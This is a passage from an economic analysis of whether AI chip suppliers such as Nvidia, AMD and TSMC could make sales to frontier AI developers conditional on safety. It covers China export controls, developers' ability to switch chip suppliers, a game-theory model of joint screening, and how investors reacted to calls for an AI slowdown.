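The controls affected every AI developer in China, the world's second-largest economy, whose government could respond on their behalf. In September 2025 China's competition regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator found that Nvidia had done so by discriminating unfairly against Chinese customers when it followed US export rules and offered China weaker products. Nvidia warns in its August filing that penalties or limits on its networking business could follow.

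A single developer can't retaliate against a supplier the way a government can, so the China figures overstate this part of the cost of restricting one. The difference is smaller when a government regards the developer as a national asset. If Nvidia refused chips to the leading AI company of a European or Gulf state, officials there might treat the refusal as an attack on the country's technology policy and look for ways to retaliate. Competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have already asked Nvidia how it allocates its supply, according to its filing. Nvidia could point to a law when it limited sales to China, but it could not do so for a safety condition of its own.

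### Beijing's part in the loss

US rules stopped sales of H20s from April to August 2025. Washington then granted licences, but sales barely recovered. H20 revenue was about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary, compared with the $8 billion in sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in the previous quarter. Kress told analysts that sizeable orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive market in China, according to Motley Fool (2025). Nvidia stated more directly in a later filing that the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

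Beijing was not solely responsible for what happened after August 2025, though. The licences covered only certain products and customers, and Beijing was also reacting to proposals in Congress to make certain features mandatory in American chips. According to Nvidia's filing, China's government then publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. Nvidia denied that there were any. The proposals had not become law, but Nvidia says that they and other drafts have already hurt its business.

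That episode matters for safety conditions that rely on monitoring after the sale. A chip that could report its location or slow down on command would help a supplier enforce its terms, but it would also give every foreign buyer, including careful ones, a reason to wonder who else could use the feature. Beijing had its own motives for raising the alarm, so the size of the effect in China is a poor guide to how a buyer in France or Japan would react.

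The US government set conditions on chip sales to China, and some buyers were willing to meet them, but the buyers' own government stopped most of the trade. A dispute between Nvidia and one developer would involve no close equivalent to Beijing's import limits. A careless developer that met a supplier's conditions would presumably take delivery of its chips.

### Huawei and the long-run cost

Nvidia complains mainly that the controls strengthened its competitors. It writes in its August filing that its exclusion from China "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". The argument is about software. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and a company with years of CUDA code finds it expensive to switch. A customer that can't buy Nvidia chips has to switch anyway. Its engineers rewrite their programs for a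 rival's chip and help find and fix faults in the rival's software, which makes switching easier for the next customer. Eventually the rival can sell to customers in other countries who are free to buy from Nvidia.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after the 2022 bans, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress in training and running models. It describes the Ascend line as behind Nvidia in performance but increasingly serviceable. Officials in both countries have also acted as if Nvidia were right that access to its chips reduces demand for Chinese ones. According to the same account, Washington allowed H200 sales partly in the hope of slowing China's push for independence in chips. Chinese regulators considered letting companies import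 H200s only if they also invested in chips from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

It is much harder to establish how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before Washington restricted the A100, and China was already spending heavily on its semiconductor industry. Beijing's refusal of most H200s in 2026 suggests that it would have protected its own chipmakers even if Washington had lifted every restriction. Other US controls have held Huawei back by denying it TSMC's best production lines and denying its Chinese manufacturers the most advanced machines. Any estimate of how much the controls helped Huawei has to subtract that effect, which Nvidia does not do in its filing. Nvidia also has an interest in blaming the controls, because it wants to sell in China.

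Nvidia's accounts do not yet show damage outside China. Revenue from customers based outside China grew by 114% between the first half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027. But a shortage can hide a loss of competitive position, because buyers who would prefer another chip still take whatever Nvidia can deliver. If Huawei or another Chinese maker becomes a serious competitor abroad, most of the effect on Nvidia would come after supply catches up with demand.

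Refusing one developer would not create another Huawei, which has needed years even with a protected market and state support. But the software argument may still apply more strongly to a frontier developer than to a typical Chinese customer. Such a developer employs some of the best engineers in the field. If Nvidia's refusal pushed them onto AMD's chips, AMD would gain their software improvements and could offer them to everyone else. AMD's chips are also much closer to Nvidia's in performance than Huawei's were in 2022. Refusing a few of the most capable developers could therefore help a rival out of proportion to their share of Nvidia's revenue.

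Nvidia also says that even the possibility of new controls has reduced demand for its products and helped competitors whose chips are less likely to face restrictions. Between 2022 and 2026 the US government changed what Nvidia could sell in China at least five times. A customer planning a data centre could hardly know which chip would be legal by the time it was built. A supplier that applied safety conditions case by case would create the same uncertainty for all its buyers, including those it never meant to refuse.

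### From a market to one buyer

Nvidia's losses in China include $4.9 billion of charges on the H20 and H200 and perhaps $8 billion of sales in the worst quarter. Huang's figure of $50 billion a year is best treated as an upper limit, because it assumes that Nvidia could have made the additional chips. These are estimates of the cost of losing a market, and they include the effects of Beijing's import restrictions, so dividing them by the number of Chinese developers would not give a reliable cost per developer.

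The licensed H200 trade gives a rough idea of why. If the ten approved companies had bought all $2.4 billion of licensed chips in equal shares, each would have accounted for $240 million in the quarter to October 2026, or 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue. Dropping one of them would have cost Nvidia almost nothing. But the US and Chinese governments were limiting what those companies could buy, and a frontier developer in California faces no such limits. The order of 100,000 chips in the earlier example, worth $4 billion, is larger than all of Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter.

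## What happens when one supplier screens and the others do not

If Nvidia refused to supply a developer, the developer could try to buy from AMD or rent Google's TPUs. Displacement is the share of the refused order that the developer obtains from other suppliers. If the developer wanted the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia chips and got the equivalent of 30,000 from AMD within a year, displacement after one year would be 30%. If later deliveries brought the total to 80,000 by the end of the second year, displacement would reach 80%, and Nvidia's refusal would mostly have delayed the developer.

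When competitors fill most of the orders a supplier refuses, that supplier can lose later orders too, and the switch defeats the purpose of refusing. A careless developer that gets all its chips from AMD can train the same model with the same poor precautions.

The closest evidence on displacement again comes from China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. Yet Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a smaller share than in earlier years. The share fell partly because American companies were buying so quickly, but Huawei clearly didn't replace everything that Nvidia could no longer sell. An American developer that Nvidia refused should find replacements more easily, since it could legally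 buy AMD's best chips.

If Nvidia refused to sell chips to a developer, how many of them the developer could replace, and how soon, would depend on its software, its existing contracts for other chips, any chips it designs itself, and the spare capacity of Nvidia's rivals.

### Moving software off CUDA

Nvidia launched CUDA, its programming system, in 2006 and made no money from it for ten years, according to Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*. Nvidia now offers more than 1,000 code libraries built on CUDA. A developer that leaves Nvidia has to replace the ones it uses.

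To move from Nvidia to AMD, engineers first translate their CUDA code into HIP, AMD's equivalent. Software tools do much of this automatically. The engineers then tune the kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on the chip. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) explains that Nvidia's chips process instructions in groups of 32 threads and AMD's in groups of 64. Code that assumes 32 will usually run on an AMD chip, but probably slowly.

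AI coding agents have greatly reduced the work in both steps. Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had done the work for AMD's MI355X chips in about three days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Bringing up a new type of chip used to take dozens of Anthropic engineers six to 12 months. The three-day effort covered only processing prompts with one model, "at a useful level of performance", and not training. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its account advertised its own product. But OpenAI engineer Philippe Tillet described something similar at an AMD event in July 2026, saying that one person had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on OpenAI's new AMD racks.

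*KernelGenBench* (2026), a test by researchers with less commercial interest in the result, had AI agents write code for 110 basic operations from PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, on Nvidia's chips and on five other platforms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took 1.67 to 2 times as long on the other platforms as on Nvidia and used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). In the worst case it took 18 hours instead of nine, a delay that matters little for a $4 billion order. The bigger problem was that the agent's code on that platform ran at 0.18 times the speed of the baseline, compared with 0.86 times on Nvidia. A developer would need several times as many chips to make up for that loss. However, at least three of the five platforms are Chinese, and AMD's software has had far more users than theirs.

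Coding agents have lowered the cost of leaving CUDA, and displacement depends on that cost. Ian Buck, the Nvidia executive who largely built CUDA, argues, perhaps rightly, that agents are also speeding up its adoption because they write CUDA code too.

The analyst Patrick Moorhead says in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* that training is harder to move to different chips than running a finished model, and that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to switch. Anthropic already trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, but says this flexibility took years to build. A reasonable guess is that a frontier developer could now move a finished model to AMD in weeks or months, while one that has trained only on Nvidia would need a year or more to move its training.

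### Which developers could leave Nvidia

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power each developer used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. It also lists the contracts or chip stocks that indicate each developer's alternatives.

| Developer | Computing power used | Chips | Contracts or stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly Nvidia; some AMD and TPUs; its own chip from late 2026 | AMD, 6 gigawatts; Broadcom, 10 gigawatts; Nvidia, 10 gigawatts (letter of intent) |
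| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Mostly TPUs | Google owns TPUs equal to almost 4 million H100s |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia, AMD | TPUs, at least $276 billion; Amazon, at least $110 billion; Nvidia, up to about $251 billion; AMD, over $20 billion |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Mostly Nvidia; also AMD and TPUs | $65 billion of computing contracts of all kinds |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Nvidia | Over 220,000 Nvidia processors in one data centre, rented to Anthropic |

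Google is the hyperscaler least vulnerable to pressure from Nvidia. About three quarters of its computing power comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

Anthropic has spread its orders most widely. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the total value of its deals, which run to 2036, at between $782 billion and $807 billion. That total mixes minimums, upper limits and estimates. Nvidia chips account for just under a third of it and TPUs for about half. Anthropic rents the Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, so Nvidia would have to impose conditions on all four to stop Anthropic from getting more. Nearly half of this Nvidia capacity comes from SpaceXAI, under a contract that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice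 from early 2027.

OpenAI is catching up. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and its AMD agreement alone covers about three times as much. The gigawatt figures in the table come from Tamindir's Turkish article *OpenAI rakibinin Kapısını Çaldı*. They are plans for several years, and most of the hardware doesn't exist yet. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a smaller contract from November 2026, under which the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years. OpenAI also plans to buy Google's TPUs, but *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out*, in The Straits Times, reports that the companies haven't settled the terms. Tamindir says the work of adapting OpenAI's models to TPUs is at an early stage.

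AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a self-published tally, puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion, most of them with Oracle and Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly OpenAI could redirect the money. The $65 billion figure for Meta also comes from this tally.

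Meta could move much of its everyday work to AMD chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, a paper by Meta engineers, reports that models able to run on AMD chips make up over 60% of the company's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. Those models aren't necessarily running on AMD chips now, and Meta would still need to get the chips.

xAI would struggle most. CNA's *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* describes the Memphis data centre that xAI's parent rents to Anthropic, with its 220,000 Nvidia processors. Anthropic's wider contract with SpaceXAI is worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If Nvidia stopped supplying xAI, it would limit both the company's own models and the growth of a rental business worth $37 billion a year.

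Nvidia can't take back chips that are already installed, so refusing to sell to a developer would slow its growth but not reduce its existing computing power. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If Nvidia refused to supply a developer that planned to quadruple its computing power in a year using only Nvidia chips, and the developer found no replacement, it would end the year with a quarter of what it planned. If the developer had planned to get only a third of its new chips from Nvidia, it would end the year with three quarters.

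A safety condition imposed by Nvidia alone would therefore constrain xAI heavily, OpenAI and Meta moderately, Anthropic less and Google hardly at all. Nvidia could do little if Google were careless about safety, and Google would gain whenever Nvidia delayed one of the others.

### Spare capacity at Nvidia's rivals

Software that runs on AMD chips doesn't help a developer if AMD has none to sell. AMD is sold out for now, and the first chips under its Anthropic agreement will arrive in the first half of 2027. Google began selling TPUs directly to some customers in 2026, but its parent Alphabet expects to record the vast majority of the revenue in 2027, according to *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). Oracle's TPU capacity will also start in 2027. A developer that Nvidia refused in December 2026 would probably find few uncommitted chips for six months or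 more.

Even during a chip shortage, a developer refused by one supplier might be able to buy from another, because buyers can swap suppliers. Suppose Nvidia refuses to sell a developer 100,000 chips and instead sells them to a cloud company that had been about to order from AMD. The cloud company no longer needs AMD's chips, so the refused developer can buy them. Every supplier is still sold out, yet the developer has most of what it wanted, perhaps later and at a higher price. Long contracts limit such swaps, and so does software, since the cloud company's customers may insist on one type of chip.

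Some rivals may also hold back their best products. When OpenAI began renting Google's TPUs in June 2025, Google kept the most powerful ones from it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI turns to Google's AI chips to power its products, source says*. The claim comes from a single Google Cloud employee. If true, it is a rare case of a chip supplier voluntarily limiting an American frontier developer, though Google presumably did so because OpenAI competes with Gemini. Google's interest in slowing its competitors would make it a less reliable alternative for a developer that another supplier had refused, and would make any safety condition it imposed look self-serving.

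### Chips that buyers design themselves

OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom for inference, the running of finished models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that on several open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. OpenAI invited them to its laboratories for the tests.

The project took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI's figure of nine months counts only from the start of the design, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Work began in mid-2024 and OpenAI plans large-scale deployment for late 2026, so the whole process would take about two and a half years.

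That is too slow for a developer that reacts only after a supplier has refused it. But a developer that started earlier already has a partial substitute, and if a supplier refused one company, the others would have a reason to start. OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, and the next version of its Jalapeño chip is reportedly due only in 2028. Meta and Microsoft also have chip programmes, but Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

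As of late 2026, displacement looks low for the first few months after a refusal and high after two or three years, at least for the largest developers. A supplier that screens alone can expect its competitors to eventually take most of the business it refuses.

### A game with two suppliers

A simple model shows how this affects the suppliers' incentives. Each of two equal suppliers chooses either to sell to anyone or to screen buyers for safety. The table gives their yearly profits in arbitrary units, with supplier A's profit first.

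| | B sells to anyone | B screens |
|---|---|---|
| A sells to anyone | 100, 100 | 124, 79 |
| A screens | 79, 124 | 103, 103 |

As an illustration, suppose supplier A screens its buyers and supplier B doesn't, and each would earn a profit of 100 a year if neither screened. A loses 25 from buyers who fail the screening or don't want to face it. B picks up 20 of that, so displacement is 80%, and the other 5 goes to neither supplier. Careful buyers also make an AI disaster less likely, and the lower risk of a public backlash is worth 4 a year to each supplier in the long run. A therefore earns 100 − 25 + 4 = 79, and B earns 100 + 20 + 4 = 124.

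If both suppliers screen, buyers cannot switch to one that doesn't, so most accept the conditions. Each supplier then loses only 5 in sales, and the long-run benefit doubles to 8 because the whole market is screened. Each earns 100 − 5 + 8 = 103.

Suppliers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by selling to anyone, whatever the other does. If B sells to anyone, A earns 100 by doing the same and 79 by screening. If B screens, A earns 124 by selling to anyone and 103 by screening. B faces the same choice, so both sell to anyone and earn 100 each, although each would earn 103 if both screened.

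The real market has more than two suppliers, which makes joint screening harder. If Nvidia, AMD and Amazon all screened and Google didn't, refused buyers could go to Google, which would gain the sales the other three had turned down.

### When the suppliers meet again every year

Chip suppliers compete year after year, so each could promise to screen buyers for as long as the other does. Under a harsh version of this promise, if either one sells to a refused buyer, both permanently go back to selling to anyone.

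Whether the promise holds depends on how much a supplier values future profit. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit a year from now. A supplier that keeps screening earns 103 every year, which is worth

103 + 103δ + 103δ² + … = 103 / (1 − δ).

A supplier that breaks the arrangement earns 124 in the first year and 100 in every later year, which is worth

124 + 100δ / (1 − δ).

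Screening is at least as good if 103 ≥ 124(1 − δ) + 100δ. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (124 − 103) / (124 − 100) = 21/24 = 0.875.

A supplier must therefore value next year's profit at least 87.5% as much as this year's, which is an annual discount rate of about 14% or less. If it breaks the arrangement, it gains 21 once and loses 3 in every later year, so even without discounting, the losses take seven years to equal the gain.

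δ depends on both a company's discount rate and the chance that the arrangement ends for reasons such as a new chief executive, a competition lawsuit or a new supplier. Many large companies discount at less than 14%, which would meet the condition if the arrangement were certain to last. But with a 10% discount rate, a yearly chance of about 4% that it ends is enough to push δ below 0.875.

The speed of detection matters even more. If B notices within three months that A has broken the arrangement, A earns the higher profit for only one quarter, and a yearly δ of 0.59 is enough to sustain the arrangement. If B takes two years to notice, δ has to be at least 0.94. A chip supplier's sales pass through server makers and cloud companies, so a rival might well be slow to notice that a refused developer was getting chips.

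Patience makes joint screening possible but doesn't guarantee it. The suppliers already sell to anyone every year, and this is also stable because neither gains by being the only one to screen. Somebody would have to persuade them to start screening together.

### When joint screening doesn't pay

Screening by both suppliers could slow AI development enough that developers bought fewer chips. If each supplier then lost 10 in sales instead of 5, each would earn 100 − 10 + 8 = 98. The other numbers in the table would stay the same.

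Each supplier still does better by selling, whatever the other does, so from outside the market looks the same as before. But the suppliers no longer have a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from a joint change that nobody will make alone. Each earns 100 if both sell and 98 if both screen, so they wouldn't screen even if they trusted each other completely. Repeating the game wouldn't change this, because the required δ would be (124 − 98) / (124 − 100), or about 1.08, and no supplier values next year's profit above this year's.

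The two cases need different remedies. If joint screening pays 103, the suppliers need a way to trust one another, and a shared standard with outside inspectors might be enough. They would probably also welcome a law that binds them all, because it would raise their profits. If joint screening pays 98, a voluntary agreement will fail or require so little that it costs nothing. Only a change in the payoffs can work, such as a fine, legal liability or a government that buys only from suppliers that screen, and the suppliers would oppose a law that imposed such a penalty. In this model, screening becomes a supplier's best choice whatever its rival does only if the supplier expects a penalty of more than 26 a year for selling to refused buyers.

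Nobody can estimate the long-run benefit of safer buyers precisely enough to tell 103 from 98, so the suppliers may not know which case they are in. Nvidia might also gain from joint screening while AMD lost, and then someone would have to compensate AMD or force it to screen.

The suppliers' behaviour during the shortage is weak evidence about which case they are in. A supplier that screens alone now should lose much less than 25, because other buyers are waiting for the chips. If it lost only 2 and the benefit of safer buyers was still 4, it would earn 102, more than the 100 it earns by selling to anyone. Yet neither Nvidia nor AMD has announced a safety condition. Perhaps they fear that refused buyers would never come back, or they put the benefit of safer buyers far below 4. If they see almost no benefit, they are probably in the case where even joint screening doesn't pay.

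Export controls show that American chip companies can all screen buyers and stay in business when the law requires it. They can't show what happens when only one supplier screens, because they bind both Nvidia and AMD, and both comply to avoid punishment.

### Nvidia or AMD as the first to screen

The model treats the suppliers as equals, but Nvidia accounted for 61% of the AI computing power sold in the third quarter of 2024 and AMD for 12%. If buyers worth six percentage points of that market moved from Nvidia to AMD, Nvidia's sales would fall by about a tenth and AMD's would grow by half. AMD therefore has a strong incentive to sell to any buyer Nvidia refuses, once it has chips to spare.

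Nvidia has the most business to lose, but a condition from Nvidia would affect more developers than one from any other chip designer. Developers depend on Nvidia most for training, and xAI depends on it more than other developers do. Most developers would accept a mild enough condition rather than rebuild their software and wait for other chips.

Nvidia's hold on buyers is weakening. Mint reports that Moorhead thinks Nvidia could lose pricing power, because a buyer with four types of chip to choose from can bargain harder. The same bargaining power also helps a buyer resist safety conditions such as audits. Brad Gastwirth, an analyst at Circular Technology, said that Anthropic's approach is not a major near-term threat to Nvidia, which keeps its lead in performance, networking and software. Still, if Nvidia wants to use its position to set safety standards, it will probably get better terms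 in 2027 than in 2030.

AMD is poorly placed to be the first supplier to impose safety conditions. Its large customers bought from Nvidia first, and most still do, so a developer that AMD refused could return to Nvidia chips, for which it already has software. To win their business, AMD agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to roughly 10% of its shares and agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it would be unlikely to start by refusing either of them. AMD's decision would matter more if Nvidia had already announced a condition. If AMD matched it, a refused developer would lose its most obvious alternative for running CUDA-style code, though Google's and Amazon's chips would remain.

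### TSMC, and whether anyone could replace it

A developer that leaves Nvidia for another chip usually still depends on TSMC, which also makes AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and, reportedly, Jalapeño. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, which uses four families of chips, still lists its dependence on manufacturing in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, as a significant vulnerability in its filing. A developer refused by TSMC should therefore be much less likely to get chips elsewhere than one refused by Nvidia.

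But TSMC would find it hard to direct such a refusal at one careless developer. Its customers are chip designers, so it would have to threaten to withhold chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which had done nothing unsafe themselves. Nvidia, one of its most important customers, would resist. The exception is a chip that a developer designs for itself. If TSMC declined to make OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, it would mainly affect OpenAI, along with Microsoft, which The Decoder expects to buy 40% of the chips.

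People often say that TSMC has no substitute. Three companies could in principle replace it: Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC.

Samsung is the most realistic alternative to TSMC. It made Nvidia's gaming GPUs in 2020, although TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the same generation. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chips. Customers have mostly preferred TSMC for their largest AI chips, partly because Samsung has had trouble making enough working chips per wafer on its newest production lines. Samsung could probably take on one determined customer, but it couldn't quickly absorb all of Nvidia's orders.

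Intel started volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in 2025, mainly for its own processors. In July of that year it warned investors that it might abandon the next process, 14A, if it couldn't find a large outside customer. A designer that TSMC had refused would be the kind of customer Intel was looking for. The designer would have to trust a manufacturer with a short record of making other companies' advanced chips, but the US government owns part of Intel and would have reason to help.

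Even a willing manufacturer couldn't start at once. Engineers fit a chip's physical design to one foundry's process, so moving it to another means redoing much of that work. A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware. OpenAI took nine months, which suggests that a designer with a finished architecture and good AI tools could be faster. The designer would still need several months for production and would have to secure memory and packaging during a shortage.

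US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. Its best remaining option was SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei took until August 2023 to release a phone with an advanced SMIC-made processor, and despite heavy state support, the chip was still well behind TSMC's best. An American designer that lost access to TSMC wouldn't use SMIC, for legal as well as technical reasons. It would probably recover sooner than Huawei, though, because it could go to Samsung or Intel, which the same rules closed to Huawei for advanced chips.

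Chip designers have no substitute for TSMC for a year or two, and only an imperfect one after that. A refusal by TSMC could delay a developer's own chip by a year or two. It would also give Samsung or Intel the large customer each has been missing, and every other designer would have to consider keeping a second manufacturer ready.

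## How suppliers profit from a race between AI developers

Developers buy AI chips to train and run models, so demand for chips depends on demand for models. Economists call this derived demand. A developer's order also depends on what its rivals order, because it may lose customers to a competitor that trains a better model on twice as many chips. Each developer therefore buys some of its chips only because its rivals are buying them too. If a safety condition made developers less anxious to keep up with each other, a supplier could lose sales even if no buyer switched to another supplier.

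### How a race raises orders

Suppose each of two developers, A and B, would buy 50,000 chips a year if it had no competitor, and adds one chip for every two that the other orders:

order of A = 50,000 + 0.5 × order of B

B follows the same rule. If both start at 50,000 chips, each raises its order to 75,000, then 87,500, then 93,750. The orders settle at 100,000 each, where neither developer wants to change its order. Together they buy 200,000 chips, twice what they would buy without the race. At the $40,000 price and 75% margin used earlier, the extra 100,000 chips bring the supplier $3 billion in gross profit.

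The race also makes cuts in orders larger. Suppose a safety condition leads A to want 10,000 fewer chips, whatever B does. A's order settles at about 86,700 and B's at about 93,300, so the supplier sells 20,000 fewer chips. B accounts for a third of that loss, although no condition applies to B.

However, B might instead try to overtake A by buying more. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that the technology analyst Dan Ives expects something similar, with Meta and others able to use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

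The supplier may also be unable to fill all the orders. If it can make only 150,000 chips a year and a race produces orders for 200,000, the queue is 50,000 chips long, and orders would have to fall by more than a quarter before the supplier sold fewer chips. During a shortage, the race therefore benefits suppliers mainly by lengthening the queue, which gives them more confidence to expand and more power over prices.

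The figure of one extra chip for every two is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual number. OpenAI's computing power grew severalfold between 2023 and 2025, but rivals, users, or both could have driven that growth. Deutsche Bank's analysts evidently think rivals matter. In a note quoted in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, they found it hard to imagine companies stepping back voluntarily while competitors pushed ahead.

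### What the largest buyers spend

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley forecasts that AI spending will pass $1.2 trillion by 2027, according to The Straits Times. Hyperscalers are buying from Nvidia alone at a rate of about $240 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reports that these purchases grew by 71% in a year, while purchases by Nvidia's other data-centre customers, including neoclouds, grew by 195%.

Nvidia's forecasts give a rough idea of how much of the $1.2 trillion would go to chips. They imply revenue of about $740 billion in the fiscal year to January 2028. If data centres still bring in 93% of that, and Nowak's figure covers the same year and the same buyers, Nvidia would receive about 57% of all AI spending. The true share could be lower, because Nowak's figure is a minimum. Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment and whole servers, and the estimate excludes other suppliers'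 chips.

On these numbers, if every buyer cut its spending by a tenth, Nvidia would lose about $69 billion of revenue a year. That is more than the $44 billion to $62 billion that Jefferies thought the November export rule might cost it.

### How investors priced a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking frontier developers to slow the rate at which their models improve. He proposed permanent outside evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards and more international cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable, he stressed that he was not asking anyone to halt training, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed him. Investors still sold chip shares, although nothing in the essay asks anyone to buy fewer chips, as finanzen.at's investment column *Anthropic Just Asked the AI Industry to Slow Down* (2026) pointed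 out.

| | Change at the close, Monday 14 September |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% |
| Broadcom | −4.8% |
| AMD | −4.4% |
| TSMC (US-listed shares) | −3.5% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.8% |
| Dow Jones software index | +3.3% |

The figures for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom come from 郑 (2026), *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, and the one for TSMC comes from 張 (2026), *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％*. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) gives the figures for the chip and software indices, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) gives those for the two sectors. IBTimes Australia's headline, *AMD Stock Sinks 5.94% to $485.46*, gives a larger fall from earlier in the day, before AMD's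 shares recovered a little.

Nvidia fell 2.9 percentage points more than the S&P 500, a difference equal to about $150 billion of its market value. AMD's shares usually move about 1.8 times as far as the market, according to IBTimes Australia, so the market's decline explains less than one percentage point of AMD's 4.4% fall.

The two biggest causes unrelated to safety were oil and interest rates. Oil prices rose, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly touched 5%, and traders put the chance of a rate rise that week at about 90%. Higher rates hurt companies whose value depends on profits far in the future, including many chip companies. But software companies' shares rose, even though they are usually sensitive to rates too.

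The large buyers of chips did better than the sellers. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were all up during the morning, and the communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, finished higher. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slows, the hyperscalers can stop building data centres and rely on their existing ones, so their cash flow rises while Nvidia's sales fall. This split is the best evidence that investors thought a slower race would hurt chip suppliers, because investors worried only about oil or interest rates would have had little reason to favour the buyers over the suppliers.

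The size of the fall is much weaker evidence. Nvidia had already lost about 5% the week before the essay, and AMD fell 3.4% on 10 September amid worries about high valuations and bond yields. Some of Monday's selling may have been a continuation of these declines. Falls of this size were also common in 2026. 聯合新聞網's *台積電ADR大跌6.7%、日月光跌幅更重 遭AI晶片股拋售潮拖累* reports that the same chip index dropped 7.9% in one day in late June, and mentions no safety news. The index dropped 5.3% on 29 July, when investors worried about interest rates and the returns on AI spending, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電ADR大跌4.5% 較台北交易溢價10.3%*.

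A one-day fall also can't be used to separate how likely investors think a slowdown is from how much damage they think it would do. If the whole 2.9 points came from the essay, investors might have seen a 10% chance that Nvidia would lose 29% of its value, or a 29% chance that it would lose 10%. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reports that Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the debate a considerable new risk factor for chip companies but did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading laboratories had only just launched large infrastructure investments.

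A week later the chip index rose 4.3% in a day and AMD rose about 10%, taking its market value to $1 trillion for the first time. Investors saw signs that AI spending was still expanding, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026). They had probably decided that developers wouldn't slow down, so the rise doesn't show that they thought a slowdown would be harmless. Luria had said on the Monday that until the laboratories announced a moratorium on training, "they're not actually slowing down".

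The reaction is weaker evidence about a safety condition, because Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, whereas a supplier that asked for test results before shipping might delay a developer by weeks or not at all.

### Huang's answer

At a public event on 14 September, Huang said that the alarm had created a false choice between rapid innovation and AI safety, according to 郑. He praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI's dangers, but agreed that the calls for a slowdown had complex motives. Asked later that week whether AI development needed to slow, he replied, "We should go as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else," according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He added that Nvidia never would or should ship unsafe products.

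That last promise is about Nvidia's own products. A chip can work perfectly while the developer who bought it trains a dangerous model, so the promise does not limit the race between Nvidia's customers.

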